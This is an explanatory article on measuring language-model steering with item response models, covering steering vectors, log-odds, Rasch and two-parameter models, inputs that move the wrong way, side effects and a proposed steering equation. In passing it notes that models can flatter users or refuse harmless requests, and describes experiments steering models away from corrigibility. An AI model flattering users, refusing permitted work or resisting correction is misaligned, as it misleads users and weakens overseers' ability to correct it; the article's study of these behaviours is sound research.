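# Item response models for measuring how reliably language models can be steered

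## What is steering, and what is an item response model?

Steering means changing a language model's behaviour at run time, without retraining it. A language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Training leaves it with habits, which may include flattering users or refusing harmless requests. Engineers can weaken such a habit, or bring it out to study it, by adding a vector of numbers to the model's internal activations or by putting an instruction in the prompt. They usually report the result as an average success rate over a set of test prompts.

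Item response theory is a family of statistical models from educational testing. In these models, each exam answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty, which are estimated separately. An average mark combines the two, so 80% on an easy exam shows less ability than 80% on a hard one. Average steering results have the same problem, and they also depend on how strongly the experimenter steered the model.

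The *concept* is the behaviour or property that the experimenter steers the model towards, such as sycophancy or formality. An *intervention* is one specific means of steering, such as one vector at one layer or one system prompt, and its *dose* is the nominal strength that the experimenter sets. An *input*, which educational testers would call an item, is one test prompt together with its scoring rule.

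### Adding a vector to the activations

Most language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. For each token, the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer reads these numbers and adds its output to them. The values at a given layer are called that layer's activations. In GPT-2-XL, which is small by present standards, the list has 1,600 numbers. Activation steering changes these numbers partway through the stack, and the remaining layers compute from the changed values.

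In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) did this with a single pair of prompts. They ran "Love" and "Hate" through a model, recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. They then multiplied the difference by a chosen number and added it to the activations of a new prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult. With the love vector added, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." A wedding vector, added at the best layer, raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

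One pair of prompts is a thin basis for a vector, because two words differ in many ways besides the intended one. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Write a multiple-choice question with two answers, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite. One of their questions on corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang.
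2. Make two copies of the question. End one with the letter of the answer that shows the concept and the other with the other letter.
3. Run both copies through the model and record the activations at one layer, at the position of the answer letter.
4. Subtract the second set of activations from the first, and average the differences over all the questions.
5. When the model answers a new prompt, add a multiple of this average at the same layer, at every token position after the prompt.

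In symbols, with hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ for the two sets of activations on question i, N for the number of questions and d for the multiplier:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻), and then h → h + d·v.

The two copies of a question differ only in their last letter, so the subtraction largely cancels the question's content but not the letter itself. If "A" always marked the concept, the vector would partly encode a preference for the letter A, so *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) randomised which letter stood for which answer.

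In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) argued for using the mean of the differences as the steering vector. If the same vector is added to every negative example, the mean difference minimises the average squared distance to the positive partners, just as the mean of a list of numbers minimises the squared deviations from it. As Im and Li point out, this result holds on average over the whole dataset and guarantees nothing about any single example. It also concerns distances between activations, not behaviour. However, the mean vector also did better in their behavioural experiments. On corrigibility questions, it brought the average probability of the target answer to 86% in a Llama chat model, compared with 64% for a vector from principal component analysis, which picks out the direction of greatest variation.

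The difference in means is still in use. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes it as a widely used estimator, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) builds its own vectors in the same way. Researchers vary which prompts they compare more than how they calculate the vector. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) compared requests with and without an added instruction, such as to format the output as JSON (a structured data format). They then left the instruction out of the prompt and added the vector. Across four models, compliance rose from about 10% to about 30%. The initial rate was above zero because the models sometimes satisfied an instruction by chance, for example by writing a sentence with no commas.

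The multiplier sets the dose, or strength, of the steering. A negative multiplier pushes away from the concept, and a very large one damages the text. *Persona Dosing* (2026) gives an example in which a steered Qwen3-8B answers whether modern architecture lacks the charm of historical styles, at requested sycophancy levels of 20, 40, 60 and 80. At 20 the model called the matter nuanced, at 40 it praised the question, at 60 it agreed, and at 80 it opened with emphatic agreement. These levels are calibrated targets for the average over many questions, so a single answer may miss them. A raw multiplier is even less informative, because multiplying one vector by 2 may give a much larger or smaller push than multiplying another by 2.

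### Grading the prompt

The other common way to steer a model is with written instructions. Chat models accept a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message, which the experimenter can write in several versions of increasing strength. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) used 104 adjectives to set personality traits at nine levels, as part of a study of 18 models. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) used seven prompts for each tendency, numbered from −3 to +3. For risk aversion, the +2 prompt tells the model to choose the safer option unless the risky one has a massive advantage, such as more than double the expected value. Level +1 states a mild preference for certainty, level 0 no systematic preference, and level −3 an unconditional preference for the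 greatest possible upside. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) recommends the same −3 to +3 scheme for locating a model on a tendency.

The numbers on such prompts indicate little more than their order. Nobody has shown that the step from "mild" to "strong" equals the step from "strong" to "absolute", and the results suggest that the steps differ. When Romero-Alvarado and colleagues steered GPT-4o towards preferring blue objects (negative numbers) or red ones (positive numbers), its estimated preference was 0.13, 0.24 and 0.17 with the prompts numbered −1, 0 and +1, but 2.47 with the +2 prompt.

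Prompts and vectors can also be used together. Panickssery and colleagues combined them on Llama 2 13B Chat and recorded the average probability that the model gave to the answer showing the concept. For corrigibility, it was 0.57 with neither, 0.83 with the vector, 0.79 with an encouraging system prompt and 0.93 with both. The vector added 26 percentage points on its own but only 14 on top of the prompt. This smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean that the prompt weakened the vector, because a probability that starts at 0.79 can rise by at most 0.21, so comparing the effects requires a scale with no upper limit.

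### Probability, odds and log-odds

Log-odds express a probability, which lies between 0 and 1, on a scale that runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, with 0 for an even chance. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 1.39. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), converts log-odds back into a probability.

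| Log-odds x | Odds | Probability σ(x) |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.98 |

The graph of the function is an S-shaped curve, steepest in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Raising the log-odds by 2 always multiplies the odds by about 7.4, but the effect on the probability depends on the starting point. Going from 0 to 2 raises the probability by 38 percentage points, while going from 2 to 4 raises it by only 10.

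In log-odds, the vector's effect on corrigibility is 1.30 without the prompt and 1.26 with it, so most of the apparent weakening came from the ceiling. The conversion is approximate because the published figures are already averages over 50 questions. The ceiling does not explain why the same vector had a much smaller effect under a system prompt that discouraged corrigibility, where it raised the probability from 0.53 to 0.59, a shift of only 0.24 in log-odds.

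### The Rasch model and the two-parameter model

The simplest item response model works directly in log-odds. It carries the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in a book of 1960. The probability that a test-taker succeeds on an item is

P = σ(θ − b),

where θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. Both lie on the same scale. When they are equal the chance of success is 0.50, and when ability exceeds difficulty by 2 it is 0.88. Only the difference between them matters.

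Real questions also differ in how well they separate strong test-takers from weak ones. The statistician Allan Birnbaum allowed for this in work published in 1968, with what is now the two-parameter logistic model:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

The new quantity a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply success rises with ability around the point θ = b. For example, if a = 2, a test-taker one unit above the item's difficulty has a 0.88 chance of success and a test-taker one unit below has a 0.12 chance, so a single answer is good evidence of which of them gave it. If a = 0.5, the chances are 0.62 and 0.38, and a single answer is weak evidence. The Rasch model is the special case in which every item has the same discrimination.

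Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service, did much to turn item response theory into a working method, and in 1980 he published a book on applying it to practical testing problems. Large examinations such as the Graduate Record Examination now rely on this method.

Researchers have since put language models in the place of students. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, with 5,255 inputs in all. They counted the safe response as correct, so "ability" in their study is closer to a disposition. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes building banks of items that measure dispositions, including items that test whether a model abandons a correct answer under social pressure. For steering, θ likewise becomes a model's baseline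 tendency to show the concept without steering, and the difficulty b becomes the degree to which an input works against the concept.

### Two models and two inputs

Suppose model A has θ = 3 and model B has θ = 1, and that an easy input has b = −1 and a hard one b = 1. The Rasch model gives these chances of success:

| | Easy input (b = −1) | Hard input (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (θ = 3) | σ(4) = 0.98 | σ(2) = 0.88 |
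| Model B (θ = 1) | σ(2) = 0.88 | σ(0) = 0.50 |

The models would score 10 points apart on a benchmark of easy inputs and 38 points apart on a benchmark of hard ones, even though the gap between their θ values is 2 in both cases.

An evaluator has to work in the other direction, from results to parameters. Suppose many repeated trials produced the four success rates in the table. In log-odds, they are 4 and 2 for model A, and 2 and 0 for model B. Subtracting one row from the other gives the difference in ability, 2, and subtracting one column from the other gives the difference in difficulty, also 2. Under the Rasch model, any three cells determine the fourth, so the evaluator can also check whether the Rasch model fits. If model B had succeeded on the hard input 88% of the time, it would not fit, because no choice of abilities and difficulties could reproduce all four rates.

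The table doesn't determine where zero lies on the scale, because adding 5 to both abilities and both difficulties leaves every probability the same. The analyst has to choose a convention, such as setting the average difficulty to zero, as in this example. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, centred the estimates on their averages when they fitted a Rasch-type model to 17 language models that marked students' answers. In the two-parameter model, the unit of the scale is also arbitrary, because doubling every θ and b and halving every a leaves the probabilities the same.

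Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected only one answer for each pair of model and input, so their data form a response matrix of ones and zeros, with a row for each model and a column for each input. A single cell gives almost no information, so the parameters have to be estimated from the whole matrix. The computer searches for the parameter values that make the observed pattern most probable, usually with some allowance for prior expectations. For example, a third model might pass the easy input above and fail the hard one. If its ability were 0, the probability of this pattern would be 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53. If its ability were 2, the probability would be 0.95 × 0.27 = 0.26, and it would be the same at −2. The best estimate is 0, midway between the two difficulties. In practice the difficulties are unknown too, and the computer estimates them together with the abilities.

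Under the Rasch model, the number of inputs a language model passes contains all the information about its ability, regardless of which inputs it passes. When every language model answers every input, the Rasch model therefore ranks them exactly as a plain average would. It also provides a scale that still holds when language models answer different inputs, and a prediction for each pair of language model and input that can be tested against the data. The two-parameter model can change the ranking because it gives more weight to success on inputs with high discrimination.

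### What the models assume

Both models assume that one trait is enough to describe each test-taker. One trait was not enough on the eight safety benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained 47% of the variance in the language models' abilities, while three factors (strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and a third they labelled contextual harm) explained 77%. An evaluator therefore has to either choose a concept narrow enough for a single θ or fit a model with several traits.

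Local independence is the assumption that, once ability and difficulty are known, the result on one input doesn't help predict the result on another. Inputs that share material tend to violate this assumption. For example, Cong and colleagues had many student answers to the same question, and a language model that misunderstood the question would probably misgrade several of them. They added a term for each combination of model and question to account for these shared errors.

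Monotonicity means that more of the trait never lowers the chance of success. This is a safe assumption for arithmetic ability, but it can fail for a tendency such as risk aversion. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. Success means choosing the middle option, which has the highest expected value. A reckless agent takes the third option and a timid one takes the first, so the chance of success rises and then falls as risk aversion grows. The researchers therefore replaced the single S-curve with a hill-shaped one. If success instead means only that the answer shows the concept, a stronger tendency should help on every input, and monotonicity becomes plausible again.

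The Rasch model also assumes that all items have equal discrimination, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected this assumption on all eight benchmarks. Within each benchmark, the estimated discriminations differed by roughly a factor of ten. Cong and colleagues still kept discrimination equal, because it would have been hard to estimate a separate value for each of a very large number of student answers from 17 language models. Both decisions are defensible. A steering study, which may have only a handful of models, will also have to choose whether to let discrimination vary between items.

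### The missing ingredient

The result of a steering test depends on the model, the input and the intervention at its dose, but the formula σ(θ − b), which suits ordinary exams with no intervention, has terms only for the model and the input. One workaround is to treat each model under each prompt as a separate test-taker, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did, and estimate a new θ each time. This shows where the model ended up, but it doesn't separate the strength of the intervention from how easily the model moves. If a vector with a multiplier of 1 moves a model from θ = 0 to θ = 2, the same two estimates could come from a strong vector acting on a model that is hard to move, or from a weak vector acting on a model that moves easily.

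## What does an average success rate hide?

An average success rate is the number of successful answers divided by the number of attempts. If an evaluator draws test prompts at random from a population, the average estimates how often the steered model will succeed on that population. This estimate requires no assumptions about abilities, difficulties or S-shaped curves, and its precision is easy to calculate. With 500 independently drawn prompts and one answer to each, the standard error is at most 2.2 percentage points. A company that will use one vector, at one dose, on one known mix of requests may need no other estimate of how often steering will succeed.

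### Why the average and the Rasch model give the same ranking

A short calculation shows why the Rasch model needs only the number of passes to estimate ability. Let xᵢ be 1 if the language model passes input i and 0 if it fails, and let r be the total number of passes. The probability of the whole pattern of answers is

Πᵢ σ(θ − bᵢ)^xᵢ · (1 − σ(θ − bᵢ))^(1 − xᵢ) = e^(rθ) · e^(−Σᵢ xᵢbᵢ) / Πᵢ (1 + e^(θ − bᵢ)).

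The middle factor, e^(−Σᵢ xᵢbᵢ), is the only one that depends on which inputs the language model passed, and it does not contain θ. It therefore has no influence on the estimate of θ, which depends on the answers only through r. Statisticians call r a *sufficient statistic* for θ. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives the most probable θ:

r = Σᵢ σ(θ − bᵢ).

The right-hand side is the expected number of passes. It rises with θ, so a larger r always gives a larger estimate of θ. When every language model answers the same inputs, the same equation applies to all of them, so ranking them by estimated θ gives the same order as ranking them by their averages, whatever the difficulties are.

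The two-parameter model replaces r with Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ, the sum of the discriminations of the inputs passed. One pass on an input with a = 2 then counts for more than three passes on inputs with a = 0.5. In *IRT scoring and the principle of consistent order*, Lacourly, San Martín and colleagues (2018) examined the effect of this weighting on Chile's university admission test in mathematics, using the answers of 63,498 students to 75 questions. Nearly 98% of the students received a higher ability estimate than some other student who had answered at least as many questions correctly, and harder ones. This happens because the estimate weights each correct answer by the question's discrimination, not its difficulty. An evaluator who ranks language models this way may have trouble explaining the result to the developer of a model that passed as many inputs as another, and harder ones, but ranked below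 it.

Other ranking methods often make little difference too. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 72 ranking methods, including item response models, with ranking by mean accuracy. Each of 20 language models answered four sets of 30 olympiad-style mathematics questions 80 times. On each set, the methods' average rank correlation with the mean-accuracy order was between 0.93 and 0.95, where 1 means an identical order, and between 19 and 34 methods reproduced the order exactly. This suggests that an evaluator with complete data and many repetitions gains little from a more elaborate ranking method, though it doesn't prove that the average is right, since the average was the standard of comparison.

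The same reasoning applies to steering at one fixed dose. If the intervention raises a language model's log-odds by the same amount on every input, the responses follow a Rasch model with θ increased by that amount. The average success rate then correctly ranks language models by their tendency *after* steering, but not by how easily steering shifts them.

### Two models with the same average

A model's *susceptibility*, s, is how far its log-odds of success move per unit of push. Suppose that one unit of dose supplies one unit of push and that all inputs respond equally, so the potency τ and the responsiveness k both equal 1. The log-odds of success at dose d are then θ − b + s·d.

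In a hypothetical benchmark, half the inputs have difficulty b = 0 and half have b = 4. Model A has little tendency to show the concept but is easy to steer (θ = −2, s = 4). Model B has a stronger tendency but is harder to steer (θ = 1, s = 1).

| | No steering | Dose 1 | Dose 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, easy inputs | 12% | 88% | 99.8% |
| Model A, hard inputs | 0.2% | 12% | 88% |
| **Model A, average** | **6%** | **50%** | **94%** |
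| Model B, easy inputs | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Model B, hard inputs | 5% | 12% | 27% |
| **Model B, average** | **39%** | **50%** | **61%** |

At dose 1 the models are indistinguishable, even if easy and hard inputs are scored separately, because both models have log-odds of 2 on the easy inputs and −2 on the hard ones. An evaluator can tell them apart only by testing another dose or no steering at all. An evaluator who tested both models only at dose 2 would conclude that steering works much better on A, and one who tested them only at dose 0.5 would rank B first. To reach 50% success on the hard inputs, model A needs a dose of 1.5 and model B needs 3.

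The 50% average also describes none of the inputs, since both models succeed on most of the easy ones and few of the hard ones. If every input had b = 2, the average would be the same, but the models would succeed half the time on each input. If 90% of the inputs were easy instead of half, both models would score 80% at dose 1, even though the models and the vector were the same.

### The same push near the ceiling

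The same shift in log-odds adds fewer percentage points when the success rate is already near 100%, so two models that are equally susceptible to steering can show very different gains if one of them often produced the target behavior before steering.

Some evidence suggests that steering acts roughly like a constant shift in log-odds. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), the share of answers matching a persona followed an S-curve as the steering multiplier grew, so its log-odds rose linearly. When the prompt already contained many examples of the persona, the share was near its maximum at every multiplier, so steering could barely raise it.

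Ceilings also affect which experiments researchers run. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) steered models away from corrigibility because they were already highly corrigible and changed less when steered towards it. A benchmark that tested only whether models could be made more corrigible might have classed corrigibility as hard to steer.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

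In these examples the vector helps on every input. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) showed how often this is not the case. Earlier studies had mostly reported averages, and this paper was the first to analyse how the effect of steering varied between inputs.

The researchers used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them from a collection that a language model had written to test other models' opinions, personalities and attitudes to risk. They steered Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat with difference-in-means vectors, computing each vector from 40% of a dataset and testing it on another 50%. They measured behaviour with the *logit difference*, which is the logit of the answer showing the concept minus the logit of the answer opposing it. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next token.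 When the model can choose only between these two answers, the logit difference equals the log-odds of choosing the one that shows the concept, so the results are already on the scale that item response models use.

For each dataset, the researchers recorded the average logit difference at seven multipliers, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line. They called its slope the *steerability*, and they calculated it for individual inputs as well. Because the multipliers are symmetric around zero, the formula for the slope reduces to

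slope = [1.5(m₁.₅ − m₋₁.₅) + (m₁ − m₋₁) + 0.5(m₀.₅ − m₋₀.₅)] / 7,

where m is the logit difference at the multiplier in the subscript. Anything that raises the logit difference equally at all seven multipliers cancels out, so the slope does not depend on how inclined the model was to show the concept at the start. That is a large improvement on a success rate. On the other hand, subtracting the vector counts as much as adding it, and a vector that only suppresses a behaviour can still earn a high slope.

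On every dataset, the slopes of individual inputs varied widely, and some were negative. Tan and colleagues called an input *anti-steerable* if its slope was negative, meaning the vector pushed the answer away from the concept. In several datasets nearly half the inputs were anti-steerable. Datasets with a high median slope, such as one on corrigibility, tended to have a single cluster of inputs around the median. Those with a low median more often had two clusters, sometimes with one below zero.

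The position and wording of the answers explained much of this variation in many datasets. Some vectors worked better when the answer showing the concept was labelled B, others when it was labelled A, and in the yes-or-no datasets, whether "yes" or "no" expressed the concept also mattered. These differences appeared even though the researchers had randomised the labels when they computed the vectors.

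*Steerability bias* means that the size of a steering vector's effect depends on the letter or position of the target answer. It differs from a language model's ordinary preference for a letter or position. An ordinary preference for B raises the log-odds of B by the same amount with and without steering, so it cancels when the two are compared. For example, suppose a vector raises the log-odds of the target answer by 2 when that answer is B and lowers them by 1 when it is A. These numbers fit a vector that pushes 0.5 towards the concept and 1.5 towards the letter B. In a balanced dataset the average effect is a positive 0.5, even though the vector makes the target answer less likely on half the inputs and promotes the letter B more than the concept.

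Some datasets had a lot of variation that neither bias explained. The choice of layer did not seem to cause the weak steering either. When the researchers repeated their search over layers on the worst datasets, they found almost the same best layer.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the vectors still worked when a system prompt or an addition to the user's message encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that steered well under the ordinary prompt usually did so under the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The same datasets tended to be steerable in both models (0.77), so the researchers described steerability as mostly a property of the dataset. The models were less similar in how much the effect varied within a dataset (0.47). The main experiments covered only two models, and all the questions were multiple-choice, so it is unclear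 how far these patterns extend to larger models and free text.

### What later studies confirmed

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested seven prompt formats for computing the steering vectors, using 36 of these multiple-choice datasets and the same Llama model. Every format had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly best. About a third of all inputs still moved in the wrong direction, and the share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. This is a close replication, so it provides little evidence about other models, but it makes an unlucky choice of prompt format a less likely explanation for the inputs that moved the wrong way.

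*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, and likewise found that many models did not improve and some got worse. Choosing a separate steering strength for each prompt helps, but some prompts still don't improve. The adaptive method in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (Becker, Chu and Lao, 2026) improved the logit difference on just over 77% of prompts.

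### Comparing each input with its own baseline

The simplest fix is to run every input with and without steering and subtract the unsteered logit difference from the steered one, which is how Braun and colleagues define the effect size. In the example of models A and B, this gives 4 for model A and 1 for model B on every input, easy or hard. Each input serves as its own control, so the subtraction cancels both the model's tendency and the input's difficulty.

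The subtraction has to be done in log-odds, separately for each input. A difference in percentage points is again distorted by the ceiling, and converting the average rates to log-odds understates the shifts. Model A's average rises from 6% to 50%, a shift of 2.7 in log-odds, and model B's rises from 39% to 50%, a shift of 0.45, but the true shifts are 4 and 1. Averaging over inputs of different difficulty flattens the S-curve, which here makes A look six times as susceptible as B instead of four times.

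Log-odds for a single input are easy to read when the answer is one of two letters and the experimenter can see the logits. A judge who marks a paragraph as sycophantic or not gives only a one or a zero, so estimating a rate for that input requires many repeated answers. Even a perfectly measured paired difference combines the strength of the vector with the susceptibility of the model. A comparison at one dose also doesn't determine what happens at other doses. Pinto (2026) documents this problem in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* for steering carried over from chat to agents.

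An average of paired differences can still hide inputs that the vector moves in the wrong direction. If a vector adds 2 to the log-odds of two-thirds of the inputs and subtracts 1 from the rest, the mean effect is 1, the same as for a vector that adds 1 everywhere. Braun and colleagues therefore also report the share of inputs with a negative effect. This share is worth reporting with any steering result, since it can be computed from the same pairs, but it counts a drop of 0.01 the same as a drop of 5.

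The share of inputs on which steering backfires is also unreliable when each input has only one sampled answer per condition. If a vector does nothing and the model succeeds on each input half the time, then by chance the model will succeed without the vector and fail with it on about a quarter of the inputs, and steering will appear to backfire on them. A harmful vector can also appear harmless on inputs that the unsteered model nearly always fails, because there are few successes to lose.

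### Adjusting for where the model started

Prompt steering raises the same problem. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) addressed it in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* with an index that accounts for the baseline. They listed statements such as "I tend to enjoy getting into confrontations" in the system prompt as the model's principles, then asked whether the model would say other statements of the same kind. They tested six models on 32 traits, steering towards and away from each, and varied the dose by changing the number of principles.

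For each trait, they summarised the answers as a probability distribution, called a profile. They then measured how far the unsteered profile p and the steered profile pₛ lay from p⁺, the profile of a model that always gives the answer showing the trait. With p⁻ for the opposite extreme, the index for steering towards the trait is

γ⁺ = [W(p, p⁺) − W(pₛ, p⁺)] / W(p⁺, p⁻).

W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The index is positive when steering brings the model closer to the extreme and negative when it pushes the model further away. Miehling and colleagues call W(p, p⁺) the steering capacity, meaning how far the model can still move.

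If each profile is a single probability and the extremes are 0 and 1, the formula becomes (1 − p) − (1 − pₛ) = pₛ − p, the ordinary gain in percentage points. This subtracts the baseline p but divides by the whole range rather than the room left above the baseline, so a model that starts near the ceiling still gets a low score. This matters because some baselines were almost completely saturated, including Phi-3-mini's on openness.

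One alternative is to divide the gain by the largest possible gain, 1 − p, where p is the starting success rate. The table shows the effect of the same shift of 2 in log-odds from three starting success rates.

| Success rate before and after | Gain in points | Gain as a share of the room left |
|---|---|---|
| 12% → 50% | 38 | 0.43 |
| 50% → 88% | 38 | 0.76 |
| 88% → 98% | 10 | 0.85 |

Dividing each model's gain by the gap between its starting success rate and 100% reverses the distortion, making the model that started highest look the most steerable. If steering shifts log-odds by the same amount for every model, neither the raw gain nor the divided gain recovers that amount.

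The index reveals patterns that a single average would miss. With one principle in the prompt, Llama 3 8B scored 0.22 on average when steered towards a trait and 0.56 when steered away from it, and most of the models showed a similar imbalance. Some of the imbalance may arise because the models had less room to move towards a trait, rather than because they were harder to steer in that direction. The curves for Phi-3-medium also rose and fell as the number of principles grew, so a model's result with one particular number of principles can be a poor summary of its steerability.

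### Missing the target and changing something else

A success rate for one concept also leaves out everything else that changed in the text. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) measured such changes in a rewriting task in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, so every text was a point in four-dimensional space. A request such as "make this harder to read and a little longer" specifies a move from the original text z₀ to a target z*. The steering error is the distance from the model's rewrite, ẑ, to z*.

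The researchers split this error into two parts. *Miscalibration* is the error along the requested direction, from moving too far or not far enough, divided by the length of the requested move. *Orthogonality* measures side effects as the error at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the length of the move the model actually made.

Suppose a user asks for reading difficulty to rise by 0.4 and formality to stay the same, and the model raises both by 0.3. A test that checks only whether the text became harder to read would record a success. The steering error is 0.32, because the text is 0.1 short on difficulty and 0.3 too formal. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Orthogonality, the sine of the angle between the requested and actual moves, is 0.3/0.42 = 0.71, since the angle is 45 degrees.

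On 2,048 requests, larger models in the Llama 3 family were better calibrated, with median miscalibration falling from 0.67 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.46 in the 70B version. Side effects hardly decreased. The lowest median orthogonality in the family was 0.72, for Llama 3.3 70B, so half of its rewrites moved at least 46 degrees away from the requested direction. A common side effect, similar to the example above, was making a text more formal when asked only to make it harder to read.

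Neither part of the steering error, miscalibration or orthogonality (which measures side effects), is safe to use alone. Before further training, Llama 3.1 8B returned the source text unchanged for 13% of the requests in a two-dimensional version of the task, which avoids all side effects but makes none of the requested changes. Training it to minimise only orthogonality nearly eliminated side effects but raised average miscalibration from 0.99 to 1.46. Training it on the whole steering error reduced miscalibration to 0.29 and left side effects roughly unchanged.

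Steering vectors also have side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards one behaviour at a time. Another language model scored the output on 67 behaviours, from 1 to 4. For each prompt, they fitted a line to the scores at five doses, and they averaged the slopes over up to 96 prompts. In 33% to 50% of the pairs of behaviours, steering towards one had a statistically significant effect on the other, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of doses. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative affected 36 other behaviours.

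The effects were often asymmetric. Steering the same model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Even this map consists of averages, though. If a vector makes the model more cautious on half the prompts and less cautious on the other half, the effects can cancel out, and the map will show no side effect.

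## How can an item response model be written for steering?

An item response model for steering adds a term for the effect of steering to the Rasch model's θ − b. The size of this effect depends on the intervention, the model and the input, so the equation below has a separate parameter for each. The equation combines parts of older statistical models, and no published study appears to have estimated all of those parts for activation steering.

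### Building the equation

Let logit P stand for the log-odds of success. The simplest way to include steering is to add the dose:

logit P = θ − b + d.

This version assumes that one unit of dose raises the log-odds by 1 for every vector, model and input. Adding three multipliers removes that assumption.

The first is the intervention's potency, τ (tau), which converts dose into push. If τ = 0.5, the experimenter needs two units of dose for one unit of push. Doubling the length of a steering vector doubles its potency, but other properties of the vector predict potency poorly. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship, across 50 behaviours, between how well a vector steers and how far apart the activations for positive and negative examples lie. An evaluator therefore has to estimate potency from the model's responses.

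The second multiplier is the model's susceptibility, s, and the third is the input's responsiveness, k. An input with k = 2 moves twice as far as one with k = 1 under the same push, and an input with a negative k moves away from the target. The full equation is

logit P = θ − b + s·τ·k·d.

| Symbol | Name | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Baseline tendency | Model and concept |
| b | Input difficulty | Input |
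| s | Susceptibility | Model and concept |
| τ | Potency | Intervention |
| k | Responsiveness | Input |
| d | Dose | The experimenter's choice |

Suppose that θ = −1, b = 1, s = 2, τ = 0.5 and k = 1.5. Without steering, the log-odds are −2, which is a 12% chance of success. A dose of 2 adds 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 3, which raises the log-odds to 1 and the chance to 73%. If k were −0.5 instead, the same dose would lower the chance to 5%.

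The numbers assigned to graded prompts indicate only the prompts' order, so the evaluator can replace τ·d with a separate push for each prompt, estimated from the data.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports the steerability slope and the share of anti-steerable inputs, which are those that move the wrong way. If the equation holds, the slope is s·τ times the average k. When s·τ is positive, the anti-steerable share is the share of inputs with a negative k.

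### Two ways for an input to be hard

An input can be hard to steer because it starts far from the target (a high b) or because it responds weakly to the intervention (a low k). A test at one dose cannot distinguish these cases. For example, suppose a model has θ = 0 and the intervention has s·τ = 2. If one input has b = 3 and k = 1 and another has b = 1.5 and k = 0.25, both have log-odds of −1 at dose 1, so the model succeeds on each 27% of the time. At dose 3, it succeeds on the first 95% of the time and on the second only 50%.

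A high b and a low k also call for different remedies. A stronger dose can overcome a high b, provided the text stays coherent. When an input has a low k, a stronger dose barely raises the success rate but still disturbs everything else the model writes, so a different vector or a prompt may be better. Testing the unsteered model shows which inputs have a high b but gives no information about k.

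### The half-effect dose

The chance of success is 50% when the log-odds are zero. Setting the equation to zero and solving for the dose gives

d₅₀ = (b − θ) / (s·τ·k).

The numerator is the distance the input has to travel, and the denominator is the distance it moves per unit of dose. For any other target probability p, the evaluator adds ln(p/(1 − p)) to the numerator, which is 2.2 for a target of 90%.

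A negative d₅₀ can mean two different things. If θ is greater than b and the denominator is positive, d₅₀ is negative because the model already succeeds more than half the time without steering. If k is negative and the model starts below 50%, d₅₀ is negative because the experimenter would have to subtract the vector to reach 50%. If k is zero, no dose will bring the model to 50%.

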